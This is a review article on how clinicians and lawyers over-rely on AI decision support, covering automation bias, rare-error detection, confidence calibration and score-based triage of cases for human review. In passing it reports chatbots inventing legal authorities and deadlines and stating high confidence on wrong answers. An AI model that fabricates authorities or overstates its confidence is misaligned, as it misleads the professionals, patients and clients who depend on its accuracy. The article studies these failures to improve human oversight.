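# Overreliance and misdirected attention when clinicians and lawyers use AI decision support

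## How professionals use AI advice and what their review is meant to catch

AI decision support is software that gives a professional an answer or a draft to work from, such as a likely diagnosis, a list of relevant court decisions or a reply to a patient's message. The doctor or lawyer stays responsible for the result, and patients, clients and courts expect that person to catch the software's mistakes. This review can fail in two ways. Overreliance means that the professional accepts AI output they should have rejected or investigated. Misdirected attention means that they have time to check only some of the output and spend it on parts that were already right.

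### Three working arrangements

How much of a case a professional sees depends on how the hospital or firm has set up the AI tool. In the simplest arrangement, the AI advises on every case and a person makes every decision. In an example from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a radiologist opens a chest X-ray on which software has already flagged a possible lung cancer. A lawyer who asks a research tool a question and gets an answer with supporting cases is in much the same position. Both can see the advice and have the means to form their own view.

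AI can also sort cases by score, so that people look closely at some and briefly, or never, at the rest. A breast screening program might send mammograms with high scores to two radiologists and those with low scores to one. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gives a legal example involving public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer. A case that once had a single dashboard recording may now have twelve video streams, and an AI can make a first sweep of them. If the sweep misses decisive footage, the defense may lose its chance to use it. Checking the sweep properly would mean watching hours of video, which would remove most of the benefit of using the AI. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, an article on the law of public decisions, describes similar triage systems in government that determine what type or quality of human judgment a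 case gets.

When professionals use AI for drafting, the AI writes the text and the professional signs it. Physicians use it to reply to patients' online portal messages. Lawyers and their staff use it for a first pass at a document, or to summarize a file or a long email chain, according to the North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026). Drafts are awkward to check because the reviewer has to go back to the chart or the case file. A summary that leaves out a drug allergy reads as smoothly as one that includes it. The reviewer may also know the case less well than an author would. AHRQ points to the generation effect, in which people remember information better when they produce it themselves, and suggests that clinicians who let software write their notes may recall less about the patient.

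### How many professionals use these tools

The American Medical Association's press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, the figure most often repeated. The underlying report, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), found that in January and February 2026, 72% of those who answered the question had at least one AI use in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. A small part of the latest rise may come from the questionnaire, which listed 17 possible uses in 2026 and 15 before.

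Physicians use AI mostly for reading and writing. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39% of physicians, while 28% used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, 19% for drafting replies to patients and 17% for help with diagnosis. Many of the experiments on clinicians' overreliance concern diagnosis, so the best-studied use is much less common than summarizing.

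Surveys of lawyers give a wider spread because their respondents and questions differed. In the State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026), use rose from 30% to 62% in two years. Legal research was the most common purpose, at 53%. Among the attorneys who used AI, 63% used ChatGPT and 30% used the leading specialist legal product. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) draws on responses from more than 700 lawyers. How often lawyers use AI may be a more informative measure than whether they use it. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 47% of law firm attorneys used AI three or more times a week, up from 27% a year earlier.

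Training has not kept up with AI use. The D.C. Bar, citing an industry survey, reports that 54% of law firms have no structured AI training. The American Medical Association found that 27% of physicians had received no AI training from any source.

### Overreliance, automation bias and where the ideas came from

Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, means rejecting advice that was right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people accept AI advice in the right cases, and they warn against measuring trust or the rate of agreement with the AI instead. Trust is an attitude rather than a behavior, and someone may have to rely on a system they distrust. Agreement rates can hide overreliance. A doctor who accepts every suggestion from a system that is right 95 times in 100 will look excellent on that measure, despite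 having overrelied all five times the system was wrong. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so the results may not apply to radiologists or trial lawyers.

Automation bias is one cause of overreliance. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, whose definition *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a study of hiring, described it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Put plainly, the advice takes the place of the person's own search for evidence and their weighing of it. Two kinds of mistake follow:

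- A commission error comes from following wrong advice. A radiologist sends a patient home because the software rated a tumor as harmless, or a lawyer cites a decision that the research tool made up.
- An omission error comes from missing something because the AI did not flag it. A small shadow on a scan carries no mark and the radiologist passes over it, or nobody watches the stretch of video that the sweep left out.

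A commission error leaves something to check, such as a citation the lawyer can look up. An omission error isn't visible on the screen, and the only way to find it is to redo the work that the AI was supposed to save. Advice and drafts can lead to either kind of error, while sorting mostly leads to omission errors, because people stop looking at the cases it sets aside.

Researchers first identified most of these problems in aviation. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance, which they linked to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of a helpful system, which they traced mostly to false alarms. False alarms often multiply because designers forget how rare the event they want to detect is. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a function without considering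 the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. This last category is still relevant to clinicians, whom AHRQ describes as turning from decision-makers into reviewers of AI output.

Complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, was studied separately from automation bias until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) brought the two together and treated both as matters of attention. In the studies it reviewed, complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention. On this account, even careful people will monitor badly when they have too much to do, and telling them to be more careful doesn't reduce their workload. AHRQ notes the irony that hospitals often bring in AI to lighten clinicians' workload, but clinicians may review its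 output less carefully to get that benefit.

By 2012, the evidence extended well beyond aviation. Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed 74 papers and found much the same tendency across fields, including medicine. They called it "fairly robust and generic" (quoted in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*). It is less clear whether today's generative models make the problem worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes this as plausible because fluent, assured prose can convey more confidence than the content deserves, but it found no study that tested the idea directly.

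### Counting an AI's mistakes

When an AI checks cases for a condition, its sensitivity is the share it flags among cases that have the condition, and its specificity is the share it clears among cases that don't. Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the condition, and it depends on the population, not on the AI.

Breast screening shows why all three matter. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, about three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 women, 40 of them with cancer, are screened with an AI that has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

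| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 36 | 498 | 534 |
| AI clears the scan | 4 | 9,462 | 9,466 |
| Total | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

The AI is right about 95% of the time, but a program that cleared every woman without looking at her scan would be right 99.6% of the time. Only 36 of the 534 flagged scans, roughly one in fifteen, show a cancer. A radiologist who has just dismissed a long run of false alarms may start to dismiss the real ones, which is the disuse that Parasuraman and Riley described. The four missed cancers are among the 9,466 cleared scans, so someone looking for them would have to read an average of more than 2,300 scans for each one. If half the women had cancer, about 95% of the same AI's flags would be correct, and roughly one cleared scan in ten would contain a missed cancer.

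### Why rare errors are hard to keep looking for

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to search. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which volunteers searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

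Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing a cancer, to the normal work of 14 breast radiologists at one hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so that cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists saw, and no radiologist reported spotting a planted case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session. The group had missed 30% of the cancers in everyday work, while the six missed 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory, where half the images showed cancer. At least one of the six found each of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, and seven were found by all six, so the missed cancers were visible in the images.

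The usual explanation is that when targets are rare, people want more evidence before they call something a target, and they stop searching sooner. False alarms should then fall, and in this experiment they fell from 27% to 20%, though a difference of that size could be chance. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff instead propose a motor error, in which people who have repeatedly answered "nothing there" do so again by mistake. That may explain some laboratory misses, but it seems a poor fit for a radiologist who has to write a report on each patient. Evans and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison, since the two settings differed in more than prevalence. The radiologists believed that real patients depended on their readings only in the clinic. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them more careful there, but they missed more.

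These studies involved searches for cancers and laboratory targets, so applying their results to searches for an AI's mistakes is an inference. AHRQ makes the same inference, saying that clinicians may become less vigilant when a model rarely errs and overlook the few errors it makes. A more accurate AI can still leave fewer errors overall, even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. If the two miss rates above applied to AI review, an AI that is wrong in half of all cases, with a reviewer who misses 12% of its errors, would leave 60 errors per 1,000 cases, while an AI that is wrong in 1% of cases, with a reviewer who misses 30%, would leave three. But the reviewer of the more accurate AI would contribute less, catching 70% of its errors rather than 88%, so an organization would be wrong to count on review to catch nearly all of them.

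### The assumption behind human review

Much of the case for using these tools now rests on the belief that a human reviewer makes an imperfect AI safe. AHRQ describes the clinician as "the final filter", an arrangement people often call a human in the loop. The D.C. Bar similarly advises that lawyers remain responsible for reviewing and verifying the final output, however the work gets done. But being responsible for a mistake does not mean a reviewer is able to find it, and AHRQ says the assumption of effective and consistent reviewers "does not always hold true".

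Giving a competent professional an AI tool does not reliably improve their decisions. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, examined 45 studies and found that the tools helped in some cases but not in others. Experienced clinicians may gain less than beginners, though the studies disagreed on this. Tools that explained their suggestions could raise clinicians' trust, but could also lead them to trust wrong suggestions. A fair test therefore needs an unaided baseline, meaning how well the same professionals do on the same kind of case without AI.

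A reviewer can stop an error only by looking at the output that contains it and recognizing the mistake. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 drafts and 50 contain a serious mistake. The staff have a review budget of 200, the number they can check with care, and a detection rate of 70%, the share of errors they catch in the drafts they check. If they choose the 200 at random, they will see about ten of the faulty drafts and catch seven. The other 43 are escaped errors, about 40 of them in drafts nobody opened. Perfect reviewers would catch only three more, so choosing the right 200 would help much more than improving detection. In practice the choice often follows the AI's own confidence score, so the results depend heavily on whether the stated confidence matches how often the AI is right (its calibration) and whether wrong outputs score below right ones (its ranking ability).

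## Where an AI's confidence comes from and how it misleads

A confidence score of 92% looks the same on a screen whatever produced it. It may be the output of a network trained on labeled scans, a by-product of how a chatbot chooses its next word, a number the chatbot wrote when asked for one, or a measure of how often it gave the same answer. Each kind of score is prone to different errors, and a score that is too high on cases the AI got wrong steers reviewers away from those cases.

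### Four kinds of confidence score

A classifier sorts cases into classes, such as "cancer" and "no cancer". It computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. Raw scores of 3 for cancer and 1 for no cancer become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Training raises the probability of the correct label on the training cases, but the formula doesn't guarantee that 88% of the cases given a 0.88 probability of cancer will be cancers.

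Language models also compute probabilities, but for words. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assign a probability to each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, software can read the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D when the model answers and treat the highest as its confidence. This is harder with free text because, as *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) points out, the probability of a string of words is not the probability of the decision those words express. For example, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same diagnosis, but the model divides its probability between them.

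The easiest way to get a confidence score from a chatbot is to ask for one. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) had the model answer a medical question, then showed it the answer in a second prompt and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100. The rating is also generated text, and it can differ widely from the same model's token probabilities. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) found that LLaMA-3's stated confidence averaged 97%, while its token probabilities for the same answers averaged 28%, barely above the 25% that an even split across the four answer options would give.

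A model's confidence can be estimated without access to its internals by measuring how often it gives the same answer across repeated runs. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) put each ultrasound case to a model 20 times. If it chose option A 12 times, its agreement score was 60%. They also tried multiplying this score by the average confidence the model stated when it chose A, so an average of 80% would give a combined score of 48%. Repeated runs take many times as much compute as a single answer, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will get a perfect agreement score.

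"Decision models", a recent type of language model, work more like classifiers. They return a probability for each option the user lists and write no text. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the company TypeSafe released the first one, Jev, in September 2026, after training it to make its probabilities match outcomes.

Often the screen shows no confidence score, and the reader has only the tone of the prose to judge by, which is a poor guide. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law. In one problem, Perplexity made up a seven-day period for remedying a breach, where the statute requires 30 days' notice. After the 60 problems, Meta AI generated 30 more of its own, each with a verdict, an invented authority and a high confidence score.

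### Calibration

A score is well calibrated if, among all the outputs with a confidence of 80%, about 80% are right. It is overconfident if fewer are right and underconfident if more are. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers group outputs into bins by confidence, often ten of them. They take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and then average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

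ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of outputs in bin m, N is the total number of outputs, accₘ is the share of the bin's outputs that are correct, and confₘ is the bin's average confidence. A made-up example with 1,000 outputs and three bins gives an ECE of 0.07.

| Bin | Outputs | Average confidence | Right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 95% | 510 (85%) | 0.10 | 0.06 |
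| Middle | 300 | 80% | 240 (80%) | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 100 | 60% | 70 (70%) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| All | 1,000 | 87% | 820 (82%) | | 0.07 |

The best current models do about this well on general questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports 0.067 for GPT-5, 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. In the example, the high bin is overconfident and the low bin underconfident, but both add to the total. An ECE of 0.10 can come from underconfidence, as when a model gives 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so it doesn't justify Boie and colleagues' conclusion that at least one decision in ten is confidently wrong. The average also reveals little about where the errors are. In the example, 90 of the 180 wrong outputs are in the high bin, which a reviewer guided by confidence would check last.

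### Ranking ability

AUROC is the standard measure of ranking ability. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly drawn right answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one. Ties count as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

If every output in a bin of the example has the same score, the ranking ability is 0.57. Changing every 95% to 85% and every 60% to 70% reduces the calibration error to zero, but the ranking ability stays at 0.57 because the outputs are in the same order and the same 90 errors still have the higher score. Conversely, a model that gave 99% to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong ones would rank perfectly but be badly calibrated.

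Temperature scaling, the most common fix for overconfidence, works like the correction in the example. It divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before the softmax. With a temperature of 2, the raw scores of 3 and 1 become 1.5 and 0.5, and the probability of cancer drops from 0.88 to 0.73. With two options, this never changes how the cases rank by confidence. With more options, a few cases can change places, but the method adds no information about which answers are wrong.

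In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a Qwen model answered 69% of the English questions with token probabilities above 0.99, but only 66% of those answers were right. Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error. A second model, Jais, looked well calibrated after scaling because its confidence was close to its overall accuracy on almost every question. However, its scores for ranking right answers above wrong ones were between 0.58 and 0.60, so its confidence would give a reviewer little help in choosing answers to check.

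### A test on brain scans

*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a cutoff on a model's stated confidence could identify answers that were safe to accept. The study used eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. All eight could read images, one had extra medical training, and two wrote out their reasoning before answering.

The researchers tested the models on 3,888 single slices from brain MRI scans. Of these, 1,206 came from 150 patients treated for glioma, a kind of brain tumor, and 2,682 came from 100 healthy volunteers. About 70% of the patients' slices showed a tumor or changes from its treatment. For each slice, each model answered whether there was a tumor or gross abnormality and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers then tried every confidence value a model had given as a cutoff and calculated the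 error rate among the answers at or above it. Because they already had the correct answers, the test was easier to pass than a real deployment would be.

For the glioma patients, no confidence cutoff kept errors among the accepted answers to 5% or less for any of the eight models. With a 10% limit, the researchers could keep 24% of the slices using Gemma-4-12B, but no more than 2.5% using any other model. With a 20% limit, they could keep 58% using Qwen3.6-27B and 48% using Gemma-4-12B. Accepting every "tumor" answer from Gemma-4-12B, regardless of its confidence, would have been slightly better, keeping 52%.

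Gemma-4-12B's average confidence depended on which answer it gave and hardly at all on whether that answer was correct. It was 96.9% when the model correctly reported a tumor and 97.0% when it reported one that wasn't there. For "no tumor" answers, it was 90.5% whether they were right or wrong.

Sabbaghziarani and colleagues express this with a formula for the covariance between confidence and correctness, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together:

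Cov(c, z) = q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(PPV − NPV) + the covariance within each answer

Confidence is c, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The share of "yes" answers is q, while μ₁ and μ₀ are the average confidence on "yes" and "no". PPV and NPV are the shares of "yes" and "no" answers that are right. The first term on the right can be large even if the model cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and its sign depends on who the patients are. Among healthy volunteers, every "yes" is wrong and every "no" is right, so a model that is more confident when it answers "yes" is more confident when it is wrong. Among the glioma patients, "yes" was the more reliable answer for all eight models. The correlation between confidence and correctness had opposite signs in the two groups for every model, although it was close to zero for two of the models.

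A different mix of patients can make a larger share of a model's "yes" answers wrong, even when the scans come from the same source. At the original mix, 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers on the glioma slices were wrong. If only one slice in ten had shown an abnormality, and the model's sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, 81% would have been wrong.

A hospital that tested such a system on healthy people could be badly misled. InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B both looked safe on healthy volunteers because they seldom answered "yes". InternVL2.5-8B was wrong on only about 4% of the volunteers' slices, so it met the 5% target without referring any to a clinician, but it missed 58% of the abnormal slices from patients. Qwen2.5-VL-7B met the 20% target on volunteers, also without referrals, but missed 96% of the abnormal slices.

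Qwen3.6-27B's confidence also barely reflected its difficulty with small lesions. The share of lesions it found was nearly twice as high for the largest as for the smallest, but its average confidence rose only from 95% for the smallest to 96% for the largest.

These were small models that did poorly at the task. The most accurate was right on 66% of the patients' slices, and picking out a set with 5% errors is much harder when so many answers are wrong. The correct answers came from tumor outlines based on several kinds of MRI image, so a lesion may not have been visible on the one slice a model saw. The researchers partly checked for this by repeating the test for four models with only large lesions and clearly separate normal slices, and none met the 5% target. The researchers tested only stated confidence, and token probabilities or repeated runs might have done better.

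### Leading models on medical questions

The largest commercial models do better on written exam questions. Boie and colleagues gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions each, spread over 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 88.6% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.060, and GPT-5 was right 91.1% of the time with an ECE of 0.063. Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5, at 90.4%, but was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.094. Calibration also varied by subject. The average ECE across models was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, though the researchers did not control for question difficulty.

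The good calibration figures for Claude and GPT-5 don't show whether a clinician could find errors by checking low-confidence answers, because ranking ability (whether a model is less confident when it is wrong) was not reported. A model that was right 91% of the time and answered "91%" to everything would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help a clinician find the wrong answers. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, GPT-5's stated confidence had no significant correlation with accuracy.

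Han and colleagues measured ranking ability on 94 ultrasound cases from a teaching website. The last three columns of the table give the ranking ability of each kind of score.

| Model | Right on first answer | Stated confidence | Agreement over 20 runs | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

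Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the three models, but its stated confidence was close to useless for finding its mistakes. Checking whether its answers agreed across runs worked well. For the other two models, the differences between methods were small enough to be due to chance, given how few cases there were.

Other image tests gave similar results for stated confidence. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, a study of heart tracings, Gemini's average confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. ChatGPT's averages were 75.1% and 72.7%. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared the models' confidence with that of three dermatologists on the same 318 cases. The correlation was 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, so a rule that referred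 low-confidence cases to a clinician would have missed most of the cases the dermatologists found difficult.

Good calibration on one medical task may not carry over to another. On images of blistering diseases of the mouth, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* reports an ECE of 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.08 for Gemini Pro 3, while Boie and colleagues found the opposite order for earlier versions on exam questions. Calibration can also fail on one type of case within a task. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was right every time in most conditions and stated 75% to 85% confidence, which is too cautious. When signs of moderate Alzheimer's-type disease conflicted with signs of depression, it was right 44% of the time, but its stated confidence still averaged 73%. That condition had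 only nine trials, but a doctor might well want a second opinion on such cases.

### Leading models on legal questions

Fewer measurements exist for law. In the contract-law test, John and colleagues had chatbots rate their own confidence from 1 to 10 and defined a high-confidence error as a wrong verdict given with a rating of 9 or 10.

| Chatbot | Right (of 60) | Average confidence | High-confidence errors |
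|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 9.4 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 46 | 8.8 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 9.1 | 19 |

Meta AI gave 19 wrong verdicts, all with a confidence rating of 9 or 10. A lawyer who checked only the answers rated 8 or below would have found none of these mistakes. The chatbots did worst on ten problems about a 2018 change to the law on enforcing contracts, scoring seven, six and five out of ten. John and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict probably raised the chatbots' confidence.

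Difficulty also seems to matter. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on several sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the US law school admission test, where they averaged 59% right, and most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. People show the same pattern. One explanation is that confidence changes only a little with difficulty, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

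The most encouraging legal result comes from decision models. Demir used 5,314 passages in which a court cites an earlier case, and the model had to select the earlier court's holding from a list. In 1,670 of them, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none of these" the correct answer. The probability that four decision models gave to "none of these" distinguished altered from unaltered passages with a ranking ability of 0.73 to 0.89, high enough to help a lawyer decide which citations to read first. Jev, the most cautious of the four, still selected a wrong holding in 30% of the altered passages and selected no holding in 26% of the unaltered ones.

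Confidence scores can be useful even when they don't make a system more accurate. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) describes a system for predicting the outcome of legal cases that was no more accurate than simpler methods. But on 1,000 cases, its calibrated confidence scores let it select some to decide automatically while keeping accuracy above a set minimum.

### Why confidence goes wrong

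Part of the problem is how developers train and grade models. Demir draws on an argument by Adam Kalai and colleagues that most tests reward guessing. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting a question right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average −0.4 points, and the model would do better to abstain. Training under the usual scoring therefore favors models that answer.

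The later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant seems to make calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found this in six open-weight models. The chat format added to the problem. Models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers that appeared to come from a user, and the researchers could improve calibration just by presenting the model's answer as the user's.

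A model's stated confidence may not measure whether its answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and then choose between giving the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". The ratings predicted that choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. In the four models that answered without a reasoning step, token probabilities had a ranking ability for correctness of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. When Kumaran removed what the two signals had in common, the rest of the stated confidence still predicted the choice but was close to chance for correctness. These results suggest that when a chatbot says it is "95% sure", the figure reflects how likely it is to give the answer rather than say "I don't know" more than how likely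 the answer is to be right.

Training a model to return probabilities over the options can improve its calibration. Tang and Chen trained two versions of the same medical model on the same images, one that wrote its answers as text and one that returned a probability for each option. The second version's calibration error was up to ten times lower, and its accuracy was similar on every kind of task except counting. It also learned from more labels per image and had an extra trained component, so the output format may not explain all of the improvement.

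An AI's confidence can also mislead when the cases change. The brain scan study shows this for patients, and a change in the law can have a similar effect. John and colleagues suspect that the many older court decisions in the training data outweigh a recent statute, although they could not inspect the chatbots to confirm this. Language also matters, since both models in the Arabic and English test needed a stronger correction (a higher temperature) in Arabic. An organization that calibrates a confidence score on one set of cases has to check it again when the cases change.

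Models also keep answering when the evidence they need is missing. Tahermazandarani and colleagues gave GPT-5 500 medical questions. It answered 83% correctly, with an average confidence of 81% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04. They then replaced the right option in every question with "insufficient information." GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time. Its average confidence fell to 69%, and its ECE rose to 0.60. A model that looks almost perfectly calibrated on a standard test can therefore be poorly calibrated when the right answer is missing from the original options.

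A reader could fairly object that "insufficient information" is an odd description of a question that lacks only its right option, and that choosing the closest remaining answer isn't plainly a mistake. Demir's "none of these" option is less open to that objection, and the six text-writing models he tested still picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the altered passages. In a less convincing part of the medical study, the researchers added warnings that some clinical details might be missing and counted it as a failure when confidence hardly fell. But the questions had not changed and accuracy stayed about the same, so a well-calibrated model had no reason to lower its confidence.

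Models also differ in how much evidence they treat as enough. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the information about each of 50 simulated patients. The models could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 situations, the models did not all choose the same option. Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis in 92% of cases both when it had three quarters of the information and when it had all of it. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for another fact in half of the cases where it already had all the information.

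Finally, many scores are tied because chatbots tend to state round numbers and favor a few high ones. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, a study of children's wrist X-rays, the now outdated Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 99.4% of the images a confidence of 90. Kumaran found that a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, gave a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the questions in one test. No cutoff can divide a group of tied cases. If 900 of 1,000 drafts have a confidence of 90% and the staff have time to check 200, at least 100 of the drafts they check must come from the tied group, and they can't use the score to choose which.

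## How sorting by AI score decides which cases get a careful look

Reviewers who can check only part of an AI's output usually use a score cutoff to choose which part. Cases that score above the cutoff get little or no review, and cases below it go to a person. The score therefore affects how many errors reviewers catch. In a hypothetical example, an AI answers 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. The staff can carefully check 200 cases, and they catch 80% of the errors in the cases they check.

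### A worked example

The number of errors that escape is

Escaped errors = E(1 − r × d)

where E is the number of errors, r is the share of them in the cases sent to review, and d is the detection rate. If the score ranks cases well, the 200 lowest-scoring cases might contain 70 of the 100 errors, and 100 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) = 44 errors escape. The table compares this with three other possibilities.

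| How the cases are chosen | Cases checked | Errors among them | Missed by reviewers | In cases nobody checked | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score ranks well | 200 | 70 | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| At random | 200 | 20 | 4 | 80 | 84 |
| Score ranks errors as safe | 200 | 10 | 2 | 90 | 92 |
| Score ranks well but is inflated | 50 | 30 | 6 | 70 | 76 |

The reviewers have the same detection rate in every row, so a manager who measured only that rate would see no difference between 44 escaped errors and 92. When the score ranks errors as safe, the staff would catch more of them by ignoring the AI's confidence and picking cases at random.

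In the last row, the AI puts the cases in the same order as in the first row, but all its scores are too high. Only 50 cases fall below the cutoff, although the staff have time to check 200. Recalibration lowers the scores to realistic levels, so 200 cases fall below the cutoff again and the number of escaped errors returns to 44. The staff could get the same result without recalibration by always checking the 200 lowest-scoring cases, but they would still check only 200 in a month when the AI made twice as many errors.

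Recalibration does not fix the third row, where the cases are in the wrong order. Reversing the order would help if the staff knew that the score ranked the cases backwards. But in the brain scan study, the score's direction differed between patients and healthy volunteers, so a reversal that helped with one group would have made the order worse for the other.

A score can also rank badly in only part of its range. Doku (2026) proves in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that raising the cutoff can lower accuracy among the accepted cases if, and only if, some band of scores is more accurate than all the cases above it taken together. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of 300 cases with a confidence between 90% and 95%, but in only 85% of 500 cases above 95%. A cutoff of 90% accepts all 800 cases, and the AI is right in 89% of them. A hospital that raises the cutoff to 95% as a precaution gives its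 staff 300 more cases to check, and accuracy among the cases it still accepts drops to 85%.

Doku found reversals like this in a system that predicted movie ratings and based its confidence on how many past ratings it had. When the test ratings came from a later period, this confidence score did no better than a random one. Moving the cutoff couldn't help, because the score measured how much data the system had, while the errors came from outdated data. A legal research tool trained on many decisions from before a change in the law could have the same problem.

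### A quick glance at the accepted cases

Staff may still skim the cases that a sorting rule accepts. If a glance catches a share g of the errors in those cases, the formula becomes

Escaped errors = E[1 − r × d − (1 − r) × g]

If g is 10%, the escaped errors in the table's four rows fall to 41, 76, 83 and 69. The glance catches the most errors where the ranking is worst, because more errors are left in the accepted cases, but it doesn't come close to making up for a bad ranking.

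Radiologists can spend only seconds on an X-ray that AI has classed as normal. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore reported on 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, without AI. At least four weeks later, they reported on the same X-rays with an AI that classed each one as normal, nonurgent, urgent or critical, moved the most urgent to the top of the list and suggested findings for the report. For X-rays classed as normal, the median time from opening the image to finishing the report fell from two minutes to 12 seconds.

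A glance that takes a tenth as long as a full reading must catch more than a tenth as many errors to be worth the time. If a full reading catches 80% of errors, a glance must catch more than 8%. Below that rate, staff would catch more errors by spending the same time fully reading one accepted case in ten, chosen at random.

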